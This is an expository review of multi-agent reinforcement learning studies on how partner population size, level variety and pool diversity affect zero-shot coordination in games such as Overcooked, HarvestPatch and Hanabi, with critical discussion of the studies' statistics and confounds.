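Every extra partner takes computation to train, so designers need to know how much each one helps. In an early controlled study, *Quantifying Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained populations of one to sixteen agents in four games and, in a separate experiment, varied the number of maps from 1 to 10,000. Agents in larger populations behaved more differently from one another in all four games but scored higher in only two.

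### Agents that learn together

The agents in each of these populations learn at the same time. The training program draws the players for each game at random, and every player learns from the result. The same agent can fill more than one seat, so in a two-player game, an agent in a population of two plays with itself half the time, and an agent in a population of eight does so one time in eight. A population of one is ordinary self-play.

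This is a form of population play, so the eight agents may end up with fewer conventions than eight separately trained partners in a frozen pool. The researchers test the members of the population themselves, with no separate ego agent. A designer therefore can't use the results to decide how many frozen partners to train, but other researchers have tested that question directly in Overcooked.

McKee and colleagues gave each agent the same amount of training regardless of population size, for example 3 billion timesteps in Overcooked. A population of eight therefore used eight times as much computation as a self-play agent, so any gain from size includes the benefit of that extra computation.

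### The games and the design

The four games differ in how far the players' interests coincide:

- HarvestPatch has six players who collect apples for a point each. Apples grow back faster when more of the apples around them remain, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers. The group does best if everyone holds back, but each player gains in the short term by taking more.
- Traffic Navigation has eight players who each cross a small map to reach a goal. An arrival earns a point and a collision costs one.
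- Overcooked has two cooks who share the points for each tomato soup.
- Capture the Flag has two teams of two. Players try to carry off the other team's flag, and can knock an opponent out for a while with three tags.

For each game, the researchers wrote a program that generates new maps, called levels. The Overcooked program makes rooms four to nine squares long and wide, scatters counters, pots and serving stations around them, and checks that the cooks can deliver a soup.

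In the population experiment, populations of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents each trained on a single level, with five independent runs per size (20 in Overcooked). Capture the Flag also had populations of 16. In the level experiment, single self-play agents trained on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, with ten runs for each number of levels (nine in Capture the Flag). The researchers tested these agents on their training levels and on 100 new ones.

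Levels vary widely in how many points they offer. In HarvestPatch, self-play agents that trained on one level averaged 152 points, with a standard deviation of 75 across the ten runs. A population size that happened to get levels offering more points would look better than it was. To prevent this, McKee and colleagues gave the first run at every population size the same level, the second run at every size another level, and so on.

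They did not vary population size and the number of levels together, which Zhang and colleagues later did with a frozen pool. They also tested population size only on the level where the agents had trained, so those results cover unfamiliar players on a familiar level.

The test mixed agents from two populations. In Overcooked, one cook came from each, which makes it the closest of the four games to zero-shot coordination. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, one agent joined a group from another population. In Capture the Flag, both members of a team came from the same population, and only their opponents came from the other one.

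### Expected action variation

McKee and colleagues introduced a measure called expected action variation to compare how varied the populations were. It is roughly the chance that two agents drawn from a population act differently in the same situation. To calculate it, they collected a shared set of situations from the populations' play. They sampled each agent's actions many times in each situation to estimate how often it chose each action, then compared every pair of agents and averaged the differences.

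Here is an invented example with two cooks and three situations:

| Situation | Cook A | Cook B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a tomato beside an empty pot | adds it 100% | adds it 100% | 0 |
| Facing a counter that blocks the way | left 100% | right 100% | 1 |
| Waiting for soup to cook | stays 80%, moves up 20% | stays 30%, moves up 70% | 0.5 |

The difference in the last row is half the sum of the gaps between the two cooks' percentages (50 points for staying and 50 for moving up). The average difference over the three situations is 0.5. A population whose members all act alike scores 0, and one whose members never choose the same action scores 1.

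The measure equals the chance that two agents act differently only if each agent always does the same thing in a given situation. Two cooks who each choose left or right by coin toss would differ half the time, but the measure gives 0 because it compares their probabilities, which are identical.

Researchers can apply this measure to any game without knowing the rules, but it treats different actions as variety even when they lead to the same outcome, as when one cook steps up and then left and another steps left and then up. It also doesn't count conventions. Two agents with opposite conventions in every situation score 1, but a population with four copies of each scores 0.57, although it contains the same two conventions.

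An average can also hide near-duplicates, so Zhang and colleagues, who used a related measure on pools of eight Overcooked partners, reported the most similar pair in each pool as well. In Forced Coordination, the closest pair in the MEP pool differed by only 0.005, compared with at least 0.088 in each of the other three pools.

### Larger populations were more varied

Expected action variation rose with population size in every game. The table gives the averages over five runs.

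| Population size | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 0.48 |

McKee and colleagues checked this with an analysis of variance, which compares differences between group averages with the spread within groups. The ratio of the two, F, was 367.7 in HarvestPatch, 70.5 in Traffic Navigation, 126.7 in Overcooked and 634.6 in Capture the Flag, all with p below 0.00000001. These tests include populations of one, which score 0 because they contain no pairs, but each doubling from two agents upwards also made a significant difference.

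The agents' random starting points and independent exploration, which the researchers suggest as the source of the variety, can't fully explain why it rises with population size. If the agents had trained separately, the expected difference between two of them would be the same in a group of two as in a group of eight, so the rise must come from learning together. A likely reason is that the agents in a population of two play with each other so often that they grow alike, while an agent in a population of eight meets any particular partner much less often.

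Composition also affected variation in HarvestPatch. In some populations, the researchers gave each of the four members an extra reward for reaching a target split of points between itself and others. Populations whose members had four different targets scored 0.37 for variation. Populations with identical targets and those without the extra reward both scored 0.30.

### Scores rose in two games

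The next table gives the average reward for the first three games and an Elo rating for Capture the Flag. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins.

| Population size | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
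| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1123 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1145 |

In Overcooked, agents from populations of eight scored about 50% more than self-play agents, a gain of roughly five soups per game. The effect of population size was significant (F(3,76) = 5.2, p = 0.008). More than half of the gain came with the second agent, but the evidence for exactly how scores rise with population size is weak. Populations of four (p = 0.02) and eight (p = 0.002) scored significantly higher than self-play, but populations of two did not (p = 0.10), and the differences among populations of two, four and eight were not significant.

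In the level experiment, self-play agents averaged 360 points with copies of themselves in their training kitchen, compared with about 200 in the mixed pairs. The two figures come from different numbers of runs, so the gap is only a rough estimate of what the agents lost in mixed pairs.

In Capture the Flag, increasing the population from one agent to two added 185 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 74% of matches against the weaker side. Increasing it from 8 to 16 added 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53%. Larger populations produced stronger teams, but teammates had trained together, so the ratings don't measure cooperation with strangers.

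Population size made no significant difference in HarvestPatch (F(3,16) = 0.06, p = 1.0) or Traffic Navigation (F(3,16) = 0.22, p = 1.0). A gain as large as the one in Overcooked would almost certainly have been detected. But with five runs per size and this much spread between runs, the data can't rule out a gain of up to about a fifth in either game. The tests also treat the runs as independent, although the same five levels appear at every size, so comparing the sizes level by level would probably have been more sensitive.

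### Why size may not help everywhere

McKee and colleagues didn't test an explanation for the two flat results, but their other data suggest a possible one. In Traffic Navigation, the populations varied least, and in the level experiment agents did equally well on a familiar map whichever group they joined. If unfamiliar partners barely lower an agent's performance, training with more partners has little room to improve it.

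In HarvestPatch, an agent's reward depends partly on how many apples the others leave. In the level experiment, agents trained on one level earned the highest rewards when they joined a group trained on 10,000, and agents trained on 10,000 levels earned the lowest when they joined a group trained on one. An agent may therefore score well by taking advantage of more restrained companions, which makes its reward a poor measure of coordination.

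Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Interaction Level Between Agents Helps Cost-efficient Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the more general explanation that varied partners help most where a partner's behaviour has the most effect on the agent's reward. Their measure, the level of influence, is how much information a partner's policy gives about the agent's reward. It is zero if the agent gets the same reward whoever it plays with.

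One study used a game in which two players collect two kinds of resource and then confront each other, with payoffs that depend on what each has collected. It combined four sets of payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with four maps. In each of the 16 settings, it compared self-play with populations of three and five agents that learned together, and tested them all with four checkpoints of a separate self-play agent. Moving from self-play to a population of five raised the reward by 0.3% to 29%, depending on the setting.

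A larger population helped more on maps with a higher level of influence under all four sets of payoffs, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99. But each correlation is based on just four maps, and only the strongest would be significant on its own. Chen and colleagues also warn against comparing levels of influence between games with different rewards. Their result makes it plausible that partners matter less in Traffic Navigation than in Overcooked, but doesn't establish it.

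The measure can still help designers decide how to spend a fixed training budget. Chen and colleagues trained larger populations on maps with a high level of influence and smaller ones on the others. With three of the four sets of payoffs, this gave higher average rewards than using three agents on every map. The comparison doesn't count the estimation of influence, which added 25% to the budget, although a simpler estimate that added about 8% gave comparable results.

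### More levels helped on new maps

Training on more levels improved play on new ones in all four games. The table gives the average reward on the 100 new levels, with the reward on the agents' own training levels in brackets.

| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 (152) | 6 (66) | 0.4 (360) | 3 (214) |
| 10 | 101 (115) | 28 (59) | 3 (346) | 45 (222) |
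| 100 | 110 (114) | 51 (60) | 103 (352) | 129 (174) |
| 1,000 | 110 (114) | 59 (59) | 245 (297) | 148 (159) |
| 10,000 | 113 (115) | 59 (59) | 274 (284) | 151 (162) |

The gap between training levels and new levels shrank significantly in every game (p = 0.0025 in HarvestPatch and far lower in the others). Overcooked needed the most variety. Agents trained in one kitchen scored almost nothing in a new one, and training in ten kitchens barely helped. An agent that sees only a few maps can memorise what to do in each spot, which doesn't help when the pots are in different places.

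Training on more levels sometimes lowered performance on familiar levels. In Overcooked, the average reward in the training kitchens was about a fifth lower with 10,000 training levels than with one. These averages come from different sets of levels, so McKee and colleagues also compared the agents on a single level that all of them had trained on. The Overcooked pairs that did best on that level had trained on 100 or 1,000 kitchens. In Capture the Flag, the rating on the shared level peaked at 1245 with 100 training levels and fell to 1124 with 10,000, while the rating on new levels kept rising, from 258 with one training level to 1369 with 10,000.

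Having less practice in each kitchen may account for part of the loss in performance. An Overcooked agent trains for about 5.6 million games, which are all in the same kitchen if there is only one, but 10,000 kitchens leave only about 560 games for each.

On the shared Overcooked level, two agents that had each trained only on that level worked together fairly well. Pairs generally did worse when one agent had trained only on that level and the other had trained on it and others. On new levels, an agent scored higher if it had trained on more levels, and also if its partner had.

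## Population size across nine Overcooked kitchens

McKee and colleagues varied the number of agents that learned together, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the size of a frozen partner pool, which a designer must choose in the two-stage recipe. Wang and colleagues trained ego agents on pools of three sizes in nine Overcooked kitchens, and a larger pool clearly helped only in the kitchens where cooks could make several kinds of soup. They also trained the ego agents for longer when the pool was larger, so it is hard to tell how much of any gain came from the extra partners.

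The experiment comes from ZSC-Eval, a toolkit for comparing zero-shot coordination methods on equal terms. Its unusual test partners and scoring affect what the population size results mean.

### Test partners with preferences

New self-play agents are common test partners, but when Wang and colleagues compared two sets trained with different seeds, the two sets behaved alike.

They therefore gave their test partners different goals. Each candidate partner receives the game's own reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events:

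partner's reward = game reward + w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

Each event counts as 1 in a timestep when it happens and 0 otherwise. The weights run from −20 to 10, and at most three are nonzero. A partner might, for example, lose 20 points whenever it takes an onion from the dispenser and gain 10 whenever it takes a dish. A delivery earns only 20 points and a soup needs three onions, so this partner would leave the onions to its teammate and focus on dishes. Other weights encourage or discourage filling pots, picking up soup, delivering it or standing still. Wang and colleagues keep the game's reward in the sum so that partners don't sabotage the cooking, and limit the number of weighted events to rule out very odd behaviour.

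For each set of weights, they trained two agents together. One received the altered reward and became a candidate test partner. The other received only the game's reward, so it learned to score as well as it could with that partner and served as the partner's approximate best response. They generated up to 194 candidates and discarded any that could not complete a delivery even with their best response.

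The procedure closely resembles HSP, which also trains partners with private rewards for events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and say their procedure differs mainly in restricting the rewards to more reasonable ones and in how it selects partners. The test partners therefore resemble an HSP ego agent's training partners more than they resemble an FCP ego agent's.

### Selecting partners that need different responses

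As in a training pool, partners with different preferences can call for the same response. If most candidate partners did best with a teammate who fetches onions, the average score across all of them would mainly measure how well the ego agent fetches onions.

Wang and colleagues therefore look for a subset of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible, an idea close to the coverage sets of Rahman and colleagues. They profile each best response by how often each event occurs in its games. They then put the similarities between all the profiles in a matrix and take its determinant, a number that is larger when the profiles are less alike. For two profiles with a similarity of 1 to themselves and s to each other, the determinant is 1 − s². It is 1 if the profiles have nothing in common, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0 if they are identical. The selection program repeatedly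 draws subsets, favouring those with large determinants, and keeps the best one.

The chosen partners are all fully trained. To include less skilled partners, Wang and colleagues add earlier checkpoints of the same agents. They train a new approximate best response for each checkpoint, because a partly trained agent may need a different teammate than the fully trained one does.

### BR-Prox

The table gives an invented example of BR-Prox, the ego agent's score as a share of the approximate best response's score, with four partners.

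| Test partner | Ego agent's score | Best response's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no strong preference | 240 | 400 | 0.60 |
| Half-trained cook | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Cook who avoids onions | 180 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Cook who avoids dishes | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |

The ego agent scores highest with the expert, but reaches only 60% of the maximum possible with that partner. With the half-trained cook, it scores a quarter as much but comes closer to the maximum for that pairing. The plain average of the scores, 122.5, depends mostly on the partners with whom any agent can score highly.

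Wang and colleagues combine the ratios with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest quarter and the highest quarter and averages the rest. In the example that leaves 0.60 and 0.75, for a BR-Prox of 0.675. The interquartile mean limits the effect of a few extreme values, but it can also hide gains with a few rare or difficult kinds of partner, which a larger pool might be expected to bring. Suppose training with a larger pool raised the ego agent's score with the cook who avoids dishes from 10 points to 50. The ratio would rise from 0.10 to 0.50 but still be the lowest of the four, so BR-Prox would stay at 0.675, although the ordinary mean of the ratios would rise from 0.59 to 0.69.

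The denominator is also an estimate. If training produced a poor best response to some partner, the ratio for that partner would be too high and could even exceed 1.

### The design

Wang and colleagues used four of the five classic kitchens, leaving out Cramped Room. They added Bothway Coordination, a version of Forced Coordination in which both cooks can reach onions and pots, and Blocked Corridor, in which a passage one cook wide connects the two halves of the kitchen. The other three kitchens are versions of Forced Coordination, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with several recipes, each with its own cooking time and reward. These recipes can combine onions and tomatoes, except in this version of Counter Circuit, where the soups differ only in the number of onions.

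In each kitchen, the researchers trained FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP with pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners. They gave COLE pools of 25, 50 and 75 because it builds its pool while training the ego agent and, in their judgment, needs more partners to perform well. For comparison, they also trained agents with self-play and with Yan and colleagues' method, which has no pool.

They ran each combination with five seeds, and every ego agent played 50 games with each test partner. There were 30 test partners in Asymmetric Advantages and 20 in each of the other eight kitchens, so most kitchens had 5,000 games for each method and pool size. Leoxxxxh's *ZSC-Eval-policy_pool*, a public collection of the project's trained agents, lists five separate FCP configurations for each pool size in one kitchen, so the five ego agents probably trained with different pools.

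Wang and colleagues also tested the methods in a football game with three players against one defender and a goalkeeper, but limited computing power restricted them to one pool size per method, so their evidence about pool size comes only from Overcooked.

### Where larger pools helped

Methods that use a partner pool generally did better as the pool grew, but Wang and colleagues say the improvement was apparent only in the three kitchens with several recipes. They argue that several recipes require more ways of cooperating, so an agent can learn more from extra partners. This fits the idealised game, in which a small pool covers all the conventions if there are only a few. The published charts show the scores for each pool size as bars, without figures for the gains.

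In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, all the methods scored about the same, whatever their partner pools. Self-play did nearly as well, which suggests that an agent can learn most of what it needs there without meeting any other partner. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that their self-play agents earned nearly 500 points in Asymmetric Advantages, about 25 soups per game. These two kitchens are therefore poor tests of whether training with 36 partners helps.

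FCP did not improve when its pool grew from 24 to 36, and neither did COLE when its pool grew from 50 to 75. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that neither method has an explicit mechanism for making partners differ.

For the earlier version, they also tried to measure how many different agents a pool contained. They searched a pool of 15 for the most diverse subset of each size from 2 to 15 and recorded each subset's determinant. The determinant falls to zero once a subset has to include an agent whose profile is a combination of the others'. By this measure, MEP and TrajeDi each produced only eight diverse agents out of 15.

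That count cannot exceed the number of kinds of event in the profiles, however differently the agents play, because the determinant is always zero for a larger group. Overcooked's event list has about 13 kinds, counting onions, dishes and soups separately. If the profiles used this list, no pool of 15 could have counted as fully diverse. Eight is still well below 13, so the pools probably did contain near-duplicates, but "eight out of 15" makes them look more repetitive than the method can establish.

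In the same version, Wang and colleagues linked diversity to performance in two kitchens. Larger pools increased both agent diversity and scores in Counter Circuit, but neither in Forced Coordination. The final version, which has more methods and kitchens, no longer lists the ordinary Counter Circuit among the kitchens where larger pools appear to help. The link between diversity and the benefit of larger pools is plausible, but two kitchens are weak evidence for it.

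### Expert and moderate partners

Wang and colleagues classed test partners as moderate if their score when paired with a copy of themselves was at or below the median, and as expert if it was above. The methods had lower BR-Prox with expert partners than with moderate ones, and increasing the size of the pool made less difference with experts. They suspect that the methods don't produce enough different experts even when the pool grows.

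This is believable because only a third of the policies in an FCP pool are fully trained, so tripling the pool from 12 to 36 would add just eight fully trained policies.

A lower BR-Prox with experts doesn't mean that the team delivered fewer soups, because BR-Prox divides the team's score by the score of a best response to the same partner, which is high when the partner is an expert. In the invented example, the ego agent scored four times as much with the expert as with the half-trained cook but had a lower BR-Prox with the expert.

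The median split may also separate cooks by preference as well as skill. Two copies of a cook that never handles onions will rarely finish a soup, so this cook would land in the moderate group even if it is excellent at everything else. The group probably includes both half-trained cooks and competent specialists. Part of the larger gain with moderate partners could therefore come from practice with a wider range of preferences rather than skill levels.

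### Longer training for larger pools

The ego agents with larger pools also trained for more timesteps. The table shows the settings and the average number of timesteps per pool member, calculated from those settings.

| Pool size (FCP, MEP, TrajeDi) | Training steps | Steps per member | Pool size (COLE) | Training steps | Steps per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 million | 4.2 million | 25 | 50 million | 2 million |
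| 24 | 80 million | 3.3 million | 50 | 100 million | 2 million |
| 36 | 100 million | 2.8 million | 75 | 150 million | 2 million |

For FCP, MEP and TrajeDi, the ego agent trained with 36 partners had twice as much practice overall as the one trained with 12, but a third less with each partner. If the larger pool does better, the extra training may be responsible, and if it does no better, having less practice with each partner may have cancelled out the benefit of new partners.

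Agents with larger pools trained for longer and also had more time to discover good strategies before settling on one. Wang and colleagues rewarded the ego agent for trying varied actions and gradually reduced this reward over the run. The reward reached its lowest level after 50 million steps with a pool of 12, and after 100 million with a pool of 36.

This matters most in the kitchens with several recipes, the only ones with an apparent gain from size. A cook there has more to learn, including which soups to make and how long each takes, so it is more likely to benefit from another 50 million steps even with the same 12 partners. To separate that benefit from the benefit of 24 more partners, Wang and colleagues would have needed another condition, such as training with 12 partners for 100 million steps.

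COLE stopped improving between 50 and 75 partners. Less practice with each partner doesn't obviously explain this, because average training stayed at 2 million steps per pool member. The average is only a rough guide, since COLE doesn't divide its practice evenly and its steps also create the partners. But the result fits better with a pool that had stopped gaining useful members.

MEP has a setting, β, that controls how strongly it favours difficult partners. Wang and colleagues observed that β should be small when the pool is large, but they used 0.5 throughout, so MEP's results at some sizes may be slightly worse than the method could achieve.

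Teiletche and colleagues kept the training budget fixed while they enlarged the partner pool in their own Overcooked experiment, so each added partner left less practice with the others. Larger pools were still more diverse and still raised the ego agent's score with its worst held-out partner. This is better evidence that extra partners can help by themselves, but for a different kind of partner and a different measure. Their method aims to generate distinct partners, whereas FCP leaves the differences to chance. They also measured the score with the worst partner, which BR-Prox largely ignores because it drops the lowest quarter of the ratios.

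### Seeds or checkpoints

Strouse and colleagues count the 32 agents in their FCP pool rather than its 96 policies, so their 32 and the 36 in ZSC-Eval may be counts of different things.

Wang and colleagues most likely count every policy, including checkpoints, toward population size. In the earlier version, they describe the training population as the trained self-play agents and their earlier checkpoints, following Strouse and colleagues. Their sizes are all multiples of three, which fits three checkpoints per agent. Other researchers also count this way. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* lists a "population_size" of 24 for eight FCP agents, each saved at low, middle and high skill. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), 12 agents with three checkpoints each form a "36-policy population".

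On this reading, the FCP pools of 12, 24 and 36 come from four, eight and 12 seeds. The largest has fewer than half as many separately trained agents as Strouse and colleagues' standard FCP pool, and the smallest has four, the fewest they tried. The paper is unclear on this point, and the numbers could instead count seeds, which would make the pools three times as large.

The two readings imply that returns should diminish at different points. The table applies the formula from the idealised game with ten equally likely conventions, where checkpoints add no new conventions.

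| Reported size | Seeds, if it counts policies | Expected coverage | Seeds, if it counts seeds | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 34% | 12 | 72% |
| 24 | 8 | 57% | 24 | 92% |
| 36 | 12 | 72% | 36 | 98% |

If the sizes count policies, moving from 24 to 36 should add about 15 percentage points of coverage. FCP's failure to improve would then suggest that the kitchens have few conventions, that self-play keeps finding the same ones, or that something else limits the ego agent. If the sizes count seeds, the same increase adds only six points, so a flat result is unsurprising.

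If the numbers count seeds, the steps per policy in the earlier table also fall by two-thirds, to between 0.9 million and 1.4 million for FCP.

### Choosing a specialist for each partner

An ego agent may also gain little from a larger pool because it cannot learn to respond differently to so many partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* argues that a single best response trained on a whole pool often becomes a generalist that does tolerably well with all partners without adapting to any of them, and that this problem gets worse as the pool grows.

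A signalling game of 16 rounds illustrates this. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number or passes. A correct guess scores 1 point, a wrong guess scores −1, and a pass scores 0. The game then reveals the number. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, so a Bob who meets a new Alice has to work out hers as they play.

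Guessing blindly loses half a point per round on average, but Bob can learn the code from the revealed numbers. If every one-to-one code were equally likely, a careful Bob would earn about 13 points out of 16, because he could deduce the fourth letter's number after seeing the other three. One policy with memory could therefore handle every possible Alice. The hard part for the ego agent is learning that policy, because it could settle early on a safe habit such as passing.

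The proposed method, Theory-of-Mind-based Best Response Selection (TBS), divides the work among several specialists. "Theory of mind" here means inferring what a partner intends to do. The method has three steps:

1. It groups the partners in the pool by how well they play together. The similarity of two partners is the total score when they swap teammates divided by the total when they keep their own. If two pairs earn 200 points each and 60 after swapping, their similarity is 120/400, or 0.3.
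2. It trains one best response for each group.
3. It trains networks to predict a partner's next meaningful action, such as taking an onion from the pile. One network learns from the whole pool and one from each group. During a game, TBS finds the group whose network agrees best with the whole-pool network so far, and lets that group's specialist act. It can switch at every timestep.

To study population size, the researchers replaced their usual pool of ten partners with pools of 5 to 75 in Counter Circuit, the hardest of their kitchens, and tested with 25 held-out partners. Both TBS and the single best response improved as the pool grew, and TBS's lead widened. The researchers plot both curves but don't report the size of the lead. In the signalling game, the two methods did about equally well with small pools, and TBS did better with larger ones.

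The single best response kept improving with more partners in a kitchen with one recipe, where Wang and colleagues saw no clear benefit. Several differences could explain this. The partners here are separately trained agents, each with its own random rewards for events, so 75 partners come from 75 training runs with different goals. The held-out partners come from the same procedure, so the test is matched. The range of population sizes is also much wider than Wang and colleagues' step from 12 to 36 partners.

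Training time may also explain part of TBS's growing lead. The researchers list 40 million steps for each best-response agent. If they used this setting at every pool size, the single generalist agent trained for 8 million steps per partner with a pool of five but only about 0.5 million with a pool of 75. TBS trains a separate agent for each group, so with three groups it would use 120 million steps, or about 1.6 million for each of the 75 partners, three times as many as the generalist. A generalist trained for 120 million steps would be a fairer comparison.

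Extra practice can't fully explain the lead, at least with a pool of ten. When the researchers kept the specialists but removed the module that chooses between them, the average score over seven kitchens fell. It is less clear whether choosing well explains why the lead widens at 75 partners. The shaded bands around the curves reflect variation between evaluation seeds, so they don't show how much the lead would change with another pool or training run.

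## Population size in Hanabi

In Hanabi, the same hint can have many meanings, so a small partner pool should miss most of the conventions that an unfamiliar partner might use. Agents have less to learn from extra partners in many Overcooked kitchens, which leave cooks only a few ways to work together. But large pools take a lot of compute to train. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a single self-play agent on one graphics processor took more than 40 hours for two-player Hanabi and more than 100 hours for the five-player game.

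*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, by Hui, Yu and colleagues, introduces Scalable Population Training (ScaPT), which uses fewer computing resources by simulating a whole pool of partners inside one network. The researchers compare ScaPT with two older methods at pool sizes of 2, 5, 8 and 15. Scores with unfamiliar agents rose as the pool grew to eight partners and fell at 15, but runs varied enough that the fall could be due to chance.

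### Many partners in one network

In an ordinary population, each partner has its own network and its own replay buffer, a store of past games from which it learns. ScaPT's partners share most of one network, including the memory that keeps track of the game so far. Each partner has its own small two-layer output module, which uses the shared summary of the game to choose an action. A pool of 15 therefore needs one large network and 15 small modules instead of 15 large networks.

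In ScaPT, the ego agent has a separate, ordinary network and learns at the same time as the partners, so the partner pool isn't frozen as it is in the two-stage recipe. Hui and colleagues tried six ways of dividing up the training games. The worst trained the ego agent only with the partners, and the best also had it play with a copy of itself.

Partner modules that share a memory tend to act alike. In a two-player test with nothing to make them act differently, the probability that different partners would choose the same action quickly rose to 1. The ego agent still scored well in training but poorly with agents from other runs.

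ScaPT counters this with a term based on mutual information, which here means how much an observer who knows the game so far could learn about the next action from knowing which module is playing. For an action a that module u takes after history h, the contribution is

log p(a | u, h) − log p(a | h),

where p(a | u, h) is the probability that module u chooses the action and p(a | h) is the average probability across all the modules. Suppose there are five modules, all equally likely to be playing. If all five would certainly choose the action, the contribution is log 1 − log 1 = 0. If only the module that is playing would choose it, the contribution is log 1 − log 0.2, or about 1.6.

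Hui and colleagues can't train on this quantity directly. Each module estimates the value of every action and takes the one with the highest estimate. A small change in the estimates usually leaves that choice unchanged, so the training algorithm gets no signal about which way to adjust the network. Instead, each time a module takes an action, training lowers the value that every other module assigns to that action. The researchers prove that lowering one other module's preference for the action never reduces the contribution above.

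This substitute discourages agreement even when every sensible player would make the same move, such as playing a card that is certain to fit. A weight, α, controls its strength. With α = 1, the partners stayed different and the ego agent's scores with agents from other runs improved. With α = 10, the partners became no more varied and played worse with copies of themselves.

### Five-player results

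To compare the methods with equal computing resources, the researchers also built versions of MEP and TrajeDi that use the shared network. They trained each method with four seeds at each pool size and tested the ego agents in two ways.

The first test used 40 agents from four self-play methods that are not designed for play with unfamiliar partners. *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) introduced the idea of testing with agents from other methods. The second test was same-method cross-play. The table gives average scores out of 25 with the 40 agents. The errors are probably standard errors, as in the paper's two-player results.

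| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 ± 0.60 | 7.08 ± 1.62 | 6.18 ± 1.53 |
| 5 | 8.38 ± 0.75 | 8.84 ± 0.93 | 11.35 ± 0.58 |
| 8 | 9.86 ± 1.73 | 10.48 ± 1.60 | 11.39 ± 1.60 |
| 15 | 9.01 ± 1.65 | 8.25 ± 1.09 | 9.10 ± 1.81 |

MEP scores higher than ScaPT with two partners, so a test of that size alone would rank MEP first, but the difference is smaller than either method's error. With five partners, ScaPT leads MEP by 2.5 points, a little over twice the standard error of the difference. This is the best evidence in the table that ScaPT is the better method. With eight partners, ScaPT's lead is 0.9 points, which is smaller than the errors of 1.6.

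Scores rose most between two and five partners, by 4.7 points for TrajeDi, 1.8 for MEP and 5.2 for ScaPT. From five to eight partners, TrajeDi and MEP each gained about 1.5 points, which was within the errors, and ScaPT gained 0.04.

The text of the paper gives different gains for the step from two to five partners: 3.83 for TrajeDi, 1.38 for MEP and 3.19 for ScaPT. It presents them as gains with the 40 unfamiliar agents, but they match the same-method results exactly:

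| Partners in the pool | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.08 ± 1.86 | 8.13 ± 2.11 | 7.88 ± 1.72 |
| 5 | 9.91 ± 1.48 | 9.51 ± 1.64 | 11.07 ± 1.65 |
| 8 | 9.04 ± 0.44 | 10.98 ± 0.33 | 10.61 ± 0.93 |
| 15 | 8.98 ± 0.87 | 6.78 ± 0.37 | 8.40 ± 0.83 |

The slip understates how much a larger pool helps with unfamiliar agents. The second table also shows that, from five to eight partners, only MEP improved in same-method cross-play, while TrajeDi and ScaPT fell by less than a point. This does not fully match the paper's statement that all the methods kept improving over that range.

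### Why scores may fall at 15 partners

All three methods scored lower with 15 partners than with eight on both tests, though TrajeDi barely changed in same-method cross-play. In the idealised game, only coverage counts, so adding a partner can never lower the score. If the drop is real, something outside that model must explain it.

One possible explanation is the training budget, which was 500 epochs (rounds of training) at every pool size. If the partners share the practice games equally, each partner in a pool of 15 gets about half as many games as each partner in a pool of eight. The ego agent also has less time to learn each partner's conventions. This probably matters more in Hanabi than in a cooking game, because the agent has to work out what its partner's hints mean and give hints that the partner will understand.

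The shared network may also lack the capacity for 15 sets of conventions. All 15 modules read from the same fixed-size memory, and a change that helps one module can interfere with the others.

In ScaPT, the diversity term may also become too strong as the pool grows. Each recorded move trains one module and lowers the value of that move in all the others. If the moves are divided evenly, a module in a pool of K partners undergoes K − 1 reductions for every move it learns from. That is one reduction in a pool of two, seven in a pool of eight and 14 in a pool of 15. With the same α throughout, a large pool would move closer to the overweighted setting that made the partners worse players. This can't explain the drop in MEP or TrajeDi, which use different diversity terms.

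The drops could well be due to chance too. With the 40 agents, the drops from 8 to 15 partners were 0.9 points for TrajeDi (standard error about 2.4), 2.2 for MEP (about 1.9) and 2.3 for ScaPT (about 2.4). The average drop is 1.8 points, about 1.4 standard errors if the methods are independent. They aren't fully independent, because they share the test agents, network design and training length, so drops in all three are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

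The evidence for a real fall is stronger in same-method cross-play, where MEP dropped from 10.98 to 6.78 with errors below 0.4. Those errors may understate the uncertainty, though, because four seeds give only six pairs and each seed appears in three of them. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, note that pairing each seed with all the others breaks the independence that valid confidence intervals require.

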